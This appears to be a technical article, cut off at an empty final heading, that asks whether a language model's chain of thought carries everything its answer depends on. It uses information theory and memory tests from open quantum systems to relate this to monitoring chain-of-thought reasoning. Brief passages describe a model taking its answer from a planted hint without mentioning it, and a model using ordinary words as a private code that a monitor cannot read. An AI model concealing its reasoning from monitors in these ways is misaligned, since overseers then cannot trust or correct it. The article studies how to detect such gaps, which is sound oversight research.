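# Does a Model's Answer Depend on Its Context Only Through Its Written Reasoning? Tests Drawn from Open Quantum Systems

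## What would it mean for written reasoning to carry everything the answer depends on?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given some text, it computes the probability of each possible next token, which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Many current models write at some length before they answer. When asked for 17 times 24, such a model may first write that 17 times 20 is 340 and 17 times 4 is 68, and then give 408. The text between the question and the answer is the model's chain of thought.

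*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) uses three letters for the parts of an exchange with a model. P is the prompt, meaning everything the model receives before it starts to reason, including instructions and hints. C is the chain of thought, and A is the answer. A is a random variable because the model picks its tokens at random, according to the probabilities it has computed, so the same P and C can lead to different answers.

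People who supervise AI systems read C, or have another model read it, to look for signs of intended misbehaviour. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended investing in this practice but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. Its usefulness depends on whether C contains whatever produced the answer. The claim that it does has more than one version, and one is true almost by definition. The reason involves what a model keeps in memory while it writes.

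### What a transformer computes and stores

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Gemma 3-4B, a small Google model, has 34 layers and uses vectors with 2,560 entries. Each layer adds to every vector in two steps. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and then a small network processes each vector on its own.

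Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, write the attention step out. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three fixed matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. To update position p, the layer compares the query q at p with the key k at each position j up to and including p, and turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

weight(p, j) = softmax over j of (q_p · k_j / √d)

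Here d is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and softmax converts a list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. The layer then sums the values v_j using these weights, multiplies the sum by another fixed matrix, and adds the result to the vector at p. The vector at a pronoun can therefore receive information from the noun it refers to, many words earlier. Real models run several such comparisons in parallel in each layer.

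A token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens, so its keys and values stay the same as the text grows. The model can therefore compute them once and store them in what engineers call the key-value cache. Without these stored activations, the model would have to process the whole text again for every new token. In Gemma 3-4B, the cache takes up 136 kilobytes per token, while the token's identity fits in three bytes. The model can recompute the cache from the whole text, so this difference in size doesn't mean that the cache holds information the text lacks.

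### The text as the model's state

It holds nothing more, at least in the simplest case. Generation is a recursion on the token sequence, and Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, build their account of reasoning tokens on this form:

S₀ = P
Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ, rₖ)

M is the model, ⊕ means "append", and rₖ is the random number that determines which token the model picks at step k. The sequence starts as the prompt P and grows one token at a time, first by the tokens of C and then by those of A.

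The recursion does not need to include the stored activations because the tokens determine them, as induction over the layers shows. The vector that enters the first layer at position i comes from a fixed table, so the tokens determine it. Suppose that the first i tokens determine all the vectors entering some layer at positions 1 to i. The layer applies fixed matrices, a weighted sum and a fixed network, none of which involves chance, so the same tokens determine the vectors that leave it. The result therefore holds for every layer. *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* (Magarshak, 2026) states as a lemma that the keys and values at position i are a deterministic function of the first i tokens. Chance enters only when the model picks a token, and its only effect is which token is added to the text. Anyone with the model's weights and the full text could therefore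 discard the cache and recompute it, a procedure called re-encoding.

The argument covers a plain transformer with every token retained. It fails if an operator deletes part of the text but keeps the activations that came from it, or if the architecture passes a vector from one token to the next other than through the text. Hidden state is information that affects the answer but cannot be recomputed from the written record. It is uncertain whether current commercial models are plain in this sense. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs its vectors through the same layers repeatedly. Looping within the computation of a single token would not break the induction, since it only adds more fixed steps.

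Rounding is a smaller exception. Qasim and colleagues generated 30 tokens with and without the cache on six small models and got identical text each time. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) tested three other models on school mathematics problems. In 16-bit arithmetic, the cached and recomputed texts diverged in every run, but at 32 bits the differences disappeared. These findings are compatible because Qasim and colleagues' proof assumes that numbers are always added in the same order. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can give a slightly different sum. In practice, the cache depends on the text and, very slightly, on how the machine processed it. Experimenters who compare answers before and after re-encoding have to allow for this noise.

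### The Markov property

A process has the Markov property if its present state makes its past irrelevant to its future:

Pr(Xₙ₊₁ | Xₙ, Xₙ₋₁, …, X₀) = Pr(Xₙ₊₁ | Xₙ)

Snakes and ladders has the Markov property because a player's current square fixes the odds for the next square, whatever route led there. A card game played without reshuffling lacks this property if the state is only the card now on the table, because the cards already played change the odds for the next one. Including the discard pile in the state restores the property. Almost any process becomes Markovian once the state includes enough of its history, so calling a process Markovian means little without specifying the state.

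*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) treats a language model as a Markov process with a broadly defined state. The state is the last L tokens, where L is the maximum number of tokens the model can take in, and the model is a fixed map from that state to probabilities for the next token. The state therefore includes the prompt, as long as the prompt fits within those L tokens.

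The more demanding idea is conditional independence. A is independent of P given C if

Pr(A = a | P = p, C = c) = Pr(A = a | C = c)

for every answer a and every prompt p and chain c that can occur together. Someone who already has the chain of thought then learns nothing further about the answer from the prompt. C is in that case a Markovian carrier. Jia and colleagues express the same relation by saying that C "screens off" P from A.

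### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Saying that the written text carries everything can mean that P and C together are the full state, which we call the full-state claim. For a plain transformer that retains every token, this claim follows from the induction above, and no experiment on the model's behaviour could refute it, apart from rounding effects.

It can also mean that C alone is a Markovian carrier, so that given the chain of thought, the answer does not depend further on the prompt. This carrier claim is about what a particular model has learned to do. The architecture does not guarantee it, because the model can attend to the tokens of P as freely as to those of C while it writes A.

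It can also mean that a human reader's understanding of C, which we call R, is enough. The reader claim is that, given R, neither the prompt nor the exact wording of the chain helps any further in predicting A. This is stronger than the carrier claim, because R comes from C, so anything relevant in R must also be in C. The carrier claim could hold without the reader claim if a model used ordinary words as a private code, since C would then screen off P from A while telling the reader nothing.

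The carrier claim can fail even when the model has no hidden state. Suppose two prompts ask for 17 times 24, one requesting an answer in French and the other in English. The chain of thought is the same few lines of arithmetic in both cases, but the answers are "quatre cent huit" and "four hundred and eight". The chain does not screen off the prompt, because the answer also depends on the language request, which is visible at the top of the text. Now suppose an operator deletes the French request from the text but keeps the stored activations that the model computed from it, and the answer still comes out in French. The model now has hidden state, because nobody could reproduce that answer by re-encoding the remaining text.

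An influence on the answer can be harmful even when its source is visible in the prompt. In one task, Jia and colleagues add a line to an arithmetic problem in which a Stanford professor guesses a number. They are looking for cases where the model takes its answer from the professor's guess but never mentions it in the chain of thought. This has the same logical structure as the French example, but a reader of the French exchange can guess at once what the request did, while a reader of the arithmetic sees a calculation and has no particular reason to suspect the hint.

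Conditional independence can also hold trivially. Pr(A | C) is an average over all the prompts that could have led to C. If the chain of thought begins by copying the prompt verbatim, only one prompt fits, so the independence holds whatever the model attends to while it answers. It also holds for a model that gives the same answer to everything. An intervention is a stricter test. The experimenter keeps C fixed, changes the prompt before it, and observes whether the probabilities of the answers change. That change is the direct effect of the prompt. If it is zero for every prompt and every chain, the carrier claim holds. But if the chains copy their prompts, the carrier claim can hold even when the direct effect is not zero.

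### Why overseers care

An overseer usually has both the prompt P and the chain of thought C, which under the full-state claim contain everything the answer A depends on. But to get from P and C to A, the overseer must still run the model again or be able to imitate it. The carrier claim would narrow the search, because any effect of a planted hint on the answer would have to pass through C. To rely on reading C for its meaning, the overseer would also need the reader claim, or something close to it, to hold.

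*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two scores, coverage and legibility, that measure parts of the reader claim. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) have a language model score each from 0 to 4. Full coverage means that the chain contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output, and full legibility means that an unaided human can understand it completely. The overall score is the geometric mean of the two, so a chain with complete reasoning (4) that a human can barely follow (1) gets 2. High coverage does not establish the carrier claim, because these scores measure properties of the text, and a chain can contain sound reasoning that leads to the answer even when the model took the answer from a hint.

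Reading chains of thought works well enough for people to rely on it. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that it outperforms watching a model's actions alone in practical settings, and rates frontier models as generally but not perfectly monitorable. However, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor this way as they grow more capable. It bases this on how well models reason without a chain of thought and how much they can control what they write in one, both of which OpenAI describes as imperfect proxies. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report from the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

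### Measuring how much the prompt still matters

The carrier claim is unlikely to hold exactly for any real model, but a guessing game gives one measure of how far it fails. Suppose that two prompts differ only in a hint and that the chain of thought is the same for both. The model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 with the hint and 0.3 without it. A referee tosses a fair coin to choose the prompt, runs the model, and shows only the answer to a guesser, who has to name the prompt. The best strategy is to guess "hint" after a yes and "no hint" after a no. This succeeds with probability 0.9 when the prompt contains the hint and 0.7 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.8, compared with 0.5 if the guesser doesn't see the answer.

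Total variation distance puts this advantage on a scale from 0 to 1. For two distributions p and q over the possible answers,

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

with the sum running over all answers a. In the example this is ½ (|0.9 − 0.3| + |0.1 − 0.7|) = 0.6. The link to the game is general. After each answer the guesser names whichever prompt makes that answer likelier, so the success rate is ½ Σ max(p(a), q(a)). The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half their difference, and so the best rate always comes to ½ (1 + TV). A distance of 0.6 gives 0.8 again. At distance 0 the guesser can do no better than the coin, and at distance 1 the guesser is never wrong.

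Total variation distance compares two prompts at a time. Conditional mutual information covers all of them at once, weighted by how often they occur. It rests on entropy, H, the uncertainty about a variable in bits, where a fair coin toss has one bit:

I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | P, C)

The conditional mutual information I(P; A | C) is how much knowing the prompt P reduces uncertainty about the answer A for someone who already has the chain of thought C. It is zero exactly when A is independent of P given C, and Jia and colleagues count a chain of thought as complete when I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. In the example, suppose the two prompts are equally likely given the chain. Someone who has only the chain expects "yes" with probability 0.6, an uncertainty of 0.97 bits. For someone who also has the prompt, the uncertainty is 0.47 bits if the hint was there and 0.88 bits if it was not, an average of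 0.68 bits. Knowing the prompt therefore reduces uncertainty by about 0.3 bits on average.

The quantity I(C; A | P) swaps the roles of the prompt and the chain of thought. It measures how much information the chain adds about the answer for someone who already has the prompt. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) use it in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* because they study what a monitor gains by reading the chain. Let Y be a property of the answer that the monitor wants to predict, such as whether a piece of code cheats on its tests. They prove that reading the chain can raise the accuracy of even an ideal monitor by at most √(2 I(Y; C | P)), with information measured in nats (units based on natural logarithms). If the chain carries 0.02 nats of information about Y beyond the prompt, the gain is at most 20 percentage points. They also prove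 that I(C; A | P) must be above zero for the monitor to gain anything, but that this doesn't guarantee a gain. For example, a chain of thought might determine how the code names its variables without giving any information about whether the code cheats.

The two quantities can differ completely. But if the chain just copies the prompt, both are zero, so the carrier claim holds even though a monitor who has the prompt learns nothing more from reading the chain.

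The data-processing inequality says what can happen to such differences further down the line. Suppose that a careless clerk copies out the model's answer before the guesser sees it, and writes down the opposite one time in ten. The probabilities of "yes" become 0.82 and 0.34, the distance falls from 0.6 to 0.48, and the best guessing rate drops from 0.8 to 0.74. No clerk, however clever, could have raised it. Whatever a guesser does with the copy, a guesser with the original could do too, by making the copy first. In general, if W is any channel, meaning a fixed rule that turns each input into an output, possibly with some chance involved, then

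TV(Wp, Wq) ≤ TV(p, q)

where Wp and Wq are the distributions that come out when p and q go in. Mutual information obeys a matching rule. A reader who works from C alone cannot end up with more information about the answer than C contains, however well the reader knows the model.

The inequality requires that the same channel act in both cases and that nothing else connected with the original choice enter it. The carrier claim supplies this premise for language models. If A depends on P only through C, the step from C to A is the same channel for every prompt, so one cannot identify which of two prompts the model received more reliably from the answer than from the chain of thought. This follows from the definitions alone. A plain transformer can still attend to the prompt while it writes its answer, so the premise can fail even when no hidden state is involved.

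## How do physicists detect memory hidden in an environment, and when does the test mislead?

The data-processing inequality also implies that if two histories become easier to tell apart over time, no single channel acting on the visible state can have produced the change, so something other than the visible state must have contributed. Physicists apply this reasoning to small quantum systems whose surroundings they cannot measure. When distinguishability falls and then rises, they call the rise a revival. One possible cause is backflow, in which information that had passed into the surroundings returns to the system.

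### Open systems and trace distance

A quantum system is open when it interacts with its environment (Shrikant and Mandayam, 2023, *Quantum non-Markovianity*). The simplest such system is a qubit, which has two basis states, 0 and 1, such as the ground state and an excited state of an atom. It can also be in a superposition of the two. Physicists describe a qubit with a two-by-two table called a density matrix. The diagonal entries are the probabilities of finding 0 and 1, and the off-diagonal entries, called coherences, describe superposition. Dephasing, a common form of noise, shrinks the coherences without changing the probabilities.

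A quantum channel is a rule that turns every density matrix into another valid one. It must also give valid results when the system is entangled with a second system that the channel does not act on, a requirement called complete positivity. If the environment always starts in the same state, independent of the system, the change from the start to any later time is a channel. The change between two later times may not be a channel, because by then the environment's state may depend on the system's earlier state.

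The trace distance between two density matrices ρ₁ and ρ₂ is

D(ρ₁, ρ₂) = ½ tr|ρ₁ − ρ₂|

which is half the sum of the absolute eigenvalues of their difference. When both matrices are diagonal it equals the total variation distance. The guessing game also carries over, with two states in place of two prompts and a guesser who may measure the system in any way. The best success rate is again ½(1 + D), and no channel can increase D.

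### The revival test

Breuer, Laine and Piilo (2009), in *Measure for the degree of non-Markovian behavior of quantum processes*, turned this into a definition. They start the same system in two different states, follow both, and call the process non-Markovian if the trace distance between them ever rises. Their measure adds up all the rises and takes the largest total over all pairs of starting states:

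σ(t) = (d/dt) D(ρ₁(t), ρ₂(t))

𝒩 = max over ρ₁(0), ρ₂(0) of ∫ σ(t) dt, taken over the times when σ(t) > 0

An experimenter can use the test without knowing anything about the environment. Finding the exact value of 𝒩 requires searching over pairs, but a rise for one pair gives a lower bound.

Two qubits are enough for a worked example. One is the system and the other is the whole environment, and they exchange a unit of energy, called an excitation, at a rate set by a constant g. The environment starts in 0. If the system also starts in 0, there is nothing to exchange and nothing happens. If it starts in 1, the joint state at time t is

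cos(gt) |1,0⟩ − i sin(gt) |0,1⟩

where the first number in each pair belongs to the system. The probability of finding the system in 1 is then cos²(gt), compared with zero for the other starting state. Both density matrices are diagonal, so the trace distance between them is also cos²(gt).

| gt | Trace distance | Best guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| π/4 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| π/2 | 0 | 0.5 |
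| 3π/4 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| π | 1 | 1 |

At gt = π/2 the excitation is entirely in the environment, and someone with access only to the system can do no better than chance. By gt = π the excitation has returned to the system. Each cycle adds 1 to the measure, so the measure grows without limit if nothing damps the exchange. Someone with access to both qubits would see a distance of 1 throughout. As *Non-Markovian dynamics in open quantum systems* (2015) explains, the information missing from the system lies in its correlations with the environment or in changes to the environment itself.

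Beyer, Link and colleagues (2026) produced this exchange in the laboratory, using two superconducting qubits with a coupling of about one megahertz and an added microwave drive (*Observation of Genuine Multi-Time Quantum Memory*). Without the drive, the formula gives the first zero at about 250 nanoseconds and the full return at about 500.

Larger environments usually give back only part of what they received. Breuer and colleagues calculated the measure for a two-level atom coupled to many modes of a light field. Revivals appeared once the atom's frequency was far enough from the centre of the field's spectrum. As the frequency moved further away, the revivals became more frequent but smaller, and their total eventually fell.

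### Divisibility

Rivas, Huelga and Plenio (2009), in *Entanglement and non-Markovianity of quantum evolutions*, proposed a different criterion. Let Λ(t₂, t₀) be the channel from the start t₀ to a time t₂. The process is divisible if, for every time t₁ in between,

Λ(t₂, t₀) = Λ(t₂, t₁) Λ(t₁, t₀)

and the middle step Λ(t₂, t₁) is itself a channel. Rivas and colleagues treat divisible processes as Markovian. The two-qubit exchange is not divisible. At gt = π/2 both starting states have left the system in 0, and no rule can turn that one state into 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

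They gave two ways to check. An experimenter who can fully reconstruct the channels can calculate directly whether the middle step is completely positive. Otherwise, the experimenter can entangle the system with an isolated second qubit, called an ancilla, and track the entanglement over time. A rise proves that the process is indivisible, but the process may be indivisible even if no rise appears. This kind of one-sided test is called a witness.

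A revival always implies that the process is indivisible, since a channel could not have caused it, but an indivisible process need not produce a revival. Chruściński, Kossakowski and Rivas (2011) found in *On measures of non-Markovianity* that the two criteria can disagree. As an invented example with ordinary probabilities, suppose the visible state is "yes" with probability 0.8 after history X and 0.2 after history Y, and that some time later the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.36. The distance has dropped from 0.6 to 0.54, so there is no revival. But the process is still indivisible, because a channel that produced these numbers would have to take a state that is definitely "yes" and leave it "yes" with probability 1.08, which is impossible.

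The guessing game can still expose the problem if the referee's coin is biased. If the referee chooses X five times out of six, the guesser's best strategy at the earlier time is always to say X, which succeeds 83.3 percent of the time. At the later time, the guesser does better by saying Y after a "no", and the success rate rises to 85.7 percent. For quantum systems, *Unruh effect and information flow* (Sokolov, Louko and colleagues, 2018) describes how biased odds together with an ancilla make the revival test agree with divisibility. A slightly larger ancilla does the same with a fair coin.

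To see how much the original test misses, Bäcker, Maryshchak and Strunz (2026), in *How rare are Markovian quantum dynamics?*, generated a million random qubit processes, each consisting of one channel to an earlier time and one to a later time. Of these, 99.90 percent were indivisible, and the trace distance rose for some pair of starting states in 95.39 percent, so it missed few indivisible processes in this sample. Only 36 percent met all five of the criteria they tried. The figures are a poor guide to how common memory is in laboratories, because the later channel was drawn independently of the earlier one, and systems that interact weakly with a large environment are nearly memoryless.

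### Replacing the system's state

Divisibility can also miss memory, even in ordinary random processes. If a process is Markovian, the probabilities of going from time 1 to time 3 follow from those of going from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, a relation called the Chapman–Kolmogorov equation. Gangwar and Sen (2026), in *Genuine and Non-Genuine Quantum Non-Markovianity*, point out that some processes with memory satisfy this equation too. The equation only relates pairs of times, while memory can involve three or more times together.

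Pollock, Rodríguez-Rosario and colleagues (2018), in *Operational Markov condition for quantum processes*, dealt with this by letting the experimenter intervene. They describe a process by its process tensor, a function that maps the operations an experimenter performs at successive times to the state of the system afterwards. An operation may be a measurement, a rotation, a fresh preparation or nothing at all. The process tensor contains everything that does not depend on the experimenter's choices, including the environment's initial state and how it interacts with the system.

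Their test for memory is the causal break. At some time the experimenter measures the system, discards it, and prepares a new state chosen without regard to anything that happened before. The system itself then has no way of carrying information across the break. If its later behaviour still depends on the earlier history, the environment must be involved. Sander, Kam and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum non-Markovian response spectra*, write the condition for a memoryless process in terms of probabilities:

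Pr(future | history, result at the break, new preparation) = Pr(future | new preparation)

Pollock and colleagues call a process Markovian if, after every break, its future depends only on the newly prepared state and not on earlier operations. They proved that a finite set of experiments can determine whether a process is Markovian, although the number needed can grow exponentially with the number of time steps. Two histories that lead to different futures after the same preparation are enough to prove memory.

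The two-qubit exchange shows what the causal break adds. Suppose an experimenter can watch only until gt = π/2. The trace distance falls steadily from 1 to 0, so the revival test detects no memory. Suppose instead that the experimenter discards the system at gt = π/4 and replaces it with a fresh qubit in state 0. If the original system started in 1, the environment is excited with probability ½ at the break. By gt = π/2 an excited environment has passed its excitation to the new qubit with probability ½, so the new qubit is in 1 with probability ¼. If the original system started in 0, the new qubit stays in 0. The trace distance between the two cases therefore rises from 0 just after the break to 0.25. Pollock and colleagues worked through a similar case, a partial swap between two qubits, where the distance also falls as cos² and a causal break reveals the memory.

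The same thing can happen by accident in quantum computers. Sander and colleagues describe how one job can alter parts of the hardware that users can't access, and so affect the next job even after the machine has reset its qubits.

Pollock and colleagues note that, by this standard, any system interacting with its environment under a fixed law will show some memory over more than two steps. They therefore also measure the distance δ, in relative entropy, between a process and the nearest memoryless one. After n measurements of a state that encodes the process, the probability of still mistaking it for a memoryless one is e^(−nδ). At δ = 0.01, about 300 measurements reduce this probability to 5 percent.

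### Budini's three measurements

Budini (2018), in *Quantum non-Markovian processes break conditional past-future independence*, starts from an equivalent way of stating the classical Markov property, which is that the past and the future are independent once the present is known. His test uses three measurements, with results x, y and z. The experimenter keeps only the runs with a particular middle result y and calculates the correlation between the first and last results in those runs:

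⟨zx⟩ − ⟨z⟩⟨x⟩

where the angle brackets are averages over the runs kept. For a Markovian process this is zero for every y. A standard middle measurement leaves the system in a state that y alone determines, so it acts as a causal break. A non-zero correlation is again a witness. If the correlation is zero, a different choice of measurements might still reveal memory, and some processes only show it when there are several measurements in the middle.

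### Memory with no revival

A longer wait would have exposed the memory in the two-qubit exchange. In the shallow pocket model, which Arenz, Hillier and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing decoherence from alternative quantum theories by dynamical decoupling*, introduced, no amount of waiting does. A qubit interacts with a particle that can be anywhere on a line. The interaction energy is

H = (g/2) σ_z ⊗ x

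where x is the particle's position and σ_z is +1 for one basis state of the qubit and −1 for the other. The effect is to rotate the qubit's coherence by an angle gxt, at a speed that depends on where the particle is. Each position gives a different angle, and averaging over them makes the coherence shrink. Arenz and colleagues chose a bell-shaped spread of positions with heavy tails, a Lorentzian of width γ, for which the average is exactly e^(−gγt).

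For the two equal superpositions of the basis states that differ only in sign, the trace distance is e^(−gγt), which never rises. The process is also divisible, so it is Markovian by the criterion of Rivas and colleagues too. But if the experimenter waits until gγt = 1, when the distance has dropped to 0.37, and then swaps the qubit's two basis states with a quick pulse, every rotation reverses direction. After the same wait again, all the angles have returned to zero and the distance is back at 1. Without the pulse it would have been 0.14. Similarly, runners who set off together at different steady speeds would spread out around a track, but they would reach the start together if they all turned back at the same signal.

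The pulse is not a causal break, because the qubit's state after it depends on the state before. Budini's test does provide one. Applying his formula for dephasing to the shallow pocket, with equal waits t between the three measurements, gives a correlation of

½ (1 − e^(−2gγt))

This comes to 0.43 at gγt = 1 and approaches ½ for long waits. Earlier results carry information about the particle's position, which also determines how the qubit will rotate later.

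The shallow pocket is an idealisation. Arenz and colleagues point out that exactly exponential decay requires an interaction with no upper limit on its strength. But Budini found the same behaviour in a more ordinary environment, a collection of spins that each affect the qubit slightly. The coherence decays approximately as e^(−2(gt)²), and the process looks Markovian by most of the usual criteria until the spins come back into phase much later. His correlation still approaches ½. He got similar results with a randomly fluctuating classical field in place of the spins, although the correlation fades when the waits are much longer than the time over which the field keeps its value, and vanishes if the field fluctuates infinitely fast.

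Physicists cannot tell from the decay alone which kind of environment caused it. *Dynamical Decoupling of Unbounded Hamiltonians* (2017) compares two environments that produce the same dephasing. Rapid pulses can undo the effect of one, the shallow pocket, but not of the other. Some alternatives to standard quantum theory predict that even isolated systems lose their coherence. No sequence of pulses could reverse that loss, so Arenz and colleagues proposed using pulses to test these theories.

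### Revivals with nothing flowing back

The revival test can also mislead in the other direction. Breuer and colleagues interpreted every rise in trace distance as information flowing from the environment back to the system. In *Causal and Non-Causal Revivals of Information*, Buscemi, Gangwar and colleagues (2024) showed that trace distance can rise without such a flow.

In Buscemi and colleagues' main example, the environment is a label with four equally likely values. Depending on the label, a qubit is left alone or undergoes one of three operations, which exchange its basis states, reverse the sign of a superposition, or do both. To someone who does not know the label, the qubit is then completely random, whatever its initial state was. The same operation then acts a second time, which returns the qubit to its initial state because each of the four undoes itself when repeated. Buscemi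 and colleagues track the mutual information between the qubit and a partner with which it was initially entangled. This falls from 2 bits to 0, then returns to 2.

The revival is complete, but the label has the same four equally likely values throughout, so anyone who examined it alone would learn nothing about the qubit. Suppose somebody had copied the label beforehand. The qubit and the copy together would contain 2 bits of information about the partner at every stage, even though the copy never interacts with anything. Before the revival, the observer was only missing the label needed to read the qubit.

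Buscemi and colleagues call a revival non-causal if some model consistent with the observations explains it this way, with an extra system that plays no part in the process. Otherwise the revival requires genuine backflow. They proved that every revival is genuine when the environment starts in a pure state, which rules out a hidden label. The environment in the two-qubit exchange starts in 0, which is pure, so the excitation really leaves and returns. Most real environments have a nonzero temperature and start in a mixed state, which allows either explanation.

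Under Buscemi and colleagues' definition, one of the examples in Breuer and colleagues' original paper needs no backflow, even though its value on their backflow measure is infinite. In the example, a central spin interacts with a group of other spins that start out completely random. The trace distance oscillates between 1 and 0 forever, which makes the measure infinite, and Breuer and colleagues describe this as a periodic exchange of information. But the interaction never changes the arrangement of the surrounding spins along the interaction's axis, and each arrangement rotates the central spin at a fixed speed. A locked-away copy of the arrangement would therefore account for the whole revival in trace distance.

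A related difficulty is that each of the four operations is memoryless on its own, yet averaging over runs with different labels produces apparent memory. Buscemi and colleagues mention this as a known problem with the usual definitions, under which a random mixture of Markovian processes can be non-Markovian. Counting only genuine backflow removes the problem, because mixing non-causal revivals never produces a genuine one.

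### Memory that is not quantum

Genuine memory can be classical or quantum, and Beyer and colleagues state that non-Markovian behaviour does not prove it is quantum. They call memory classical if a written record of a measurement could replace everything the environment retains at the intermediate time and determine what happens to the system next. To prove that memory is quantum, an experimenter has to rule out every explanation of this kind.

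Previous tests tried to distinguish quantum from classical memory by comparing the system at two times. Beyer and colleagues derived a quantity for three times that cannot be negative if the memory is classical, and measured it to be −0.24 ± 0.03. In the same data, they could explain each pair of times separately with classical memory.

### What carries over to ordinary probabilities

This last distinction isn't useful for language models, because the computers that run them store only classical information. Complete positivity and entangled ancillas aren't needed either. Total variation distance, the data-processing inequality, the biased coin and the causal break still apply. Pollock and colleagues describe their condition as directly analogous to one that statisticians already use for classical processes with interventions.

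The revival test can fail in both ways with ordinary bits too. For an example of memory without a revival, suppose someone tosses two fair coins in turn, then places a third heads up if the first two match and tails up if they don't. An observer who sees only the latest coin knows the first result at the start, but can learn nothing about it from the second or third coin. The distance therefore goes from 1 to 0 and stays there. The three coins also satisfy the Chapman–Kolmogorov equation. But if an experimenter sets the second coin to heads instead of tossing it, the third always matches the first, and the distance jumps back to 1.

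A revival can happen without backflow. For example, a visible bit starts equal to a secret bit, and a coin toss sets a key to 0 or 1. The visible bit flips if the key is 1, and applying the same key again later undoes any flip. The distance between the two possible secrets, as measured on the visible bit, goes from 1 to 0 and back to 1, although the key never depends on the secret.

The result of a causal break can also depend on how the experimenter carries it out. In this example, if the experimenter replaces the scrambled bit with 0 without looking at it, the final bit equals the key and reveals nothing about the secret. Suppose instead that the experimenter reads the scrambled bit, keeps only the runs in which it was 0, and again continues from 0. In those runs the key must equal the secret, so the final bit reveals the secret completely. Selecting runs by the scrambled bit created this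 link between the key and the secret, although nothing stored the secret in the key. The definition of Pollock and colleagues conditions on the result at the break, so it counts this process as non-Markovian. With the three coins and the two-qubit exchange, the dependence remains even if the experimenter never looks. This comparison follows from the definitions and is not a result from their paper.

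Experimenters can introduce selection without intending to. *Higher-Order Quantum Operations* (Taranto, Milz and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to prepare a qubit in state 0. An experimenter can measure it and keep only the runs that gave 0, or measure it and flip it whenever the result was 1. Both methods leave the qubit in the same state, but if it was correlated with its environment beforehand, they generally leave the environment in different states.

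Reading a bit or a page of text does not change it, whereas measuring a quantum system generally disturbs it. Budini's correlation can therefore be calculated from stored records of a classical process, without intervening. But these records cannot distinguish a secret stored out of sight from a hidden key that was there all along, because conditioning on the middle state is a form of selection. The only way to distinguish them is to replace the visible state without regard to what it was.

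## How does the backflow test carry over to a prompt, a chain of thought and an answer?

Machine-learning researchers have already used the physicists' test to study how a network learns. In *Process-Tensor Tomography of SGD*, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026) trained pairs of networks whose histories differed only in an early step, and measured whether their predictions then moved further apart. No published study appears to have applied the test to a chain of thought. A version for text can be derived from the definitions of P, C and A, but it is not an established result, and it shares a difficulty with the training experiment.

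### A test for memory in training

Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts their parameters slightly after each small batch of examples. The optimizer, the program that makes these adjustments, often uses momentum, meaning it keeps a running average of recent adjustments and continues partly in the same direction. The same batch can therefore change two networks with identical parameters differently if their optimizers have different running averages.

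Sevetlidis and Pavlidis start from a saved image classifier. In history A, the network trains for a few steps on 256 images altered in one way, for example with shifted colours. In history A′, it trains on the same images altered in another way, for example by blurring. Both networks then train for the same number of steps on a common second batch, B. After each stage they classify the same 2,000 test images. For each image, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis calculate the total variation distance between the two networks' class probabilities, and they average these distances over the images. If the average is D₁ after the first stage and D₂ after the second, the backflow is

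Δ = D₂ − D₁

The hypothesis is that a single channel converts the predictions after the first stage into the predictions after the second, regardless of the history. If so, the data-processing inequality gives D₂ ≤ D₁, so a positive Δ refutes the hypothesis. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis add that if the hypothesis holds to within an error of η for each history, Δ cannot exceed 2η.

They tested five network designs on two image collections, CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, under five training regimes, for a total of 50 set-ups. (Their list of contributions mentions CIFAR-10, but the experiments used CIFAR-100.) Δ was significantly positive in 35 set-ups and significantly negative in 12. Ten of the 35 were controls in which both histories received the same treatment, and their average Δ was only 0.0006. Of the other 40 set-ups, 25 had a significantly positive Δ, the largest being 0.073.

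As a causal break, they reset the optimizer between the two stages, which erases its running average and leaves the parameters unchanged. This changed Δ from 0.056 to −0.029 for a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, and Δ switched sign in 14 of the 50 set-ups. Momentum therefore accounts for much of the effect, but the results differ sharply between the two datasets. Excluding the controls, the number of set-ups with a significant rise fell from 12 to 1 out of 20 on CIFAR-100, but only from 13 to 11 out of 20 on Imagenette. The optimizer's memory cannot explain the 11 rises that remained, because only the parameters carry over to the second stage after a reset.

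Sevetlidis and Pavlidis say a possible cause is that the observable is too coarse. Two networks can give the same class probabilities on the 2,000 test images but have different parameters, and so react differently to batch B. A positive Δ shows that the predictions alone do not determine what happens next, but the parameters and the optimizer's stored average together might still determine it.

The choice of distance may also contribute. A training step can sharpen probabilities, which a channel cannot do because it only mixes them. Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 after history A and 0.5 after A′, and training on B squares the odds in both cases. The probabilities become 0.69 and 0.5, so the distance rises from 0.10 to 0.19, even though each new probability depends only on the old one. The data-processing inequality does not cover this case, because squaring the odds is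 not a channel acting on the labels. A version of the test for language models can avoid the problem by using the frequency of each answer, averaged over all the chains of thought that a prompt can produce.

### An inequality for chains and answers

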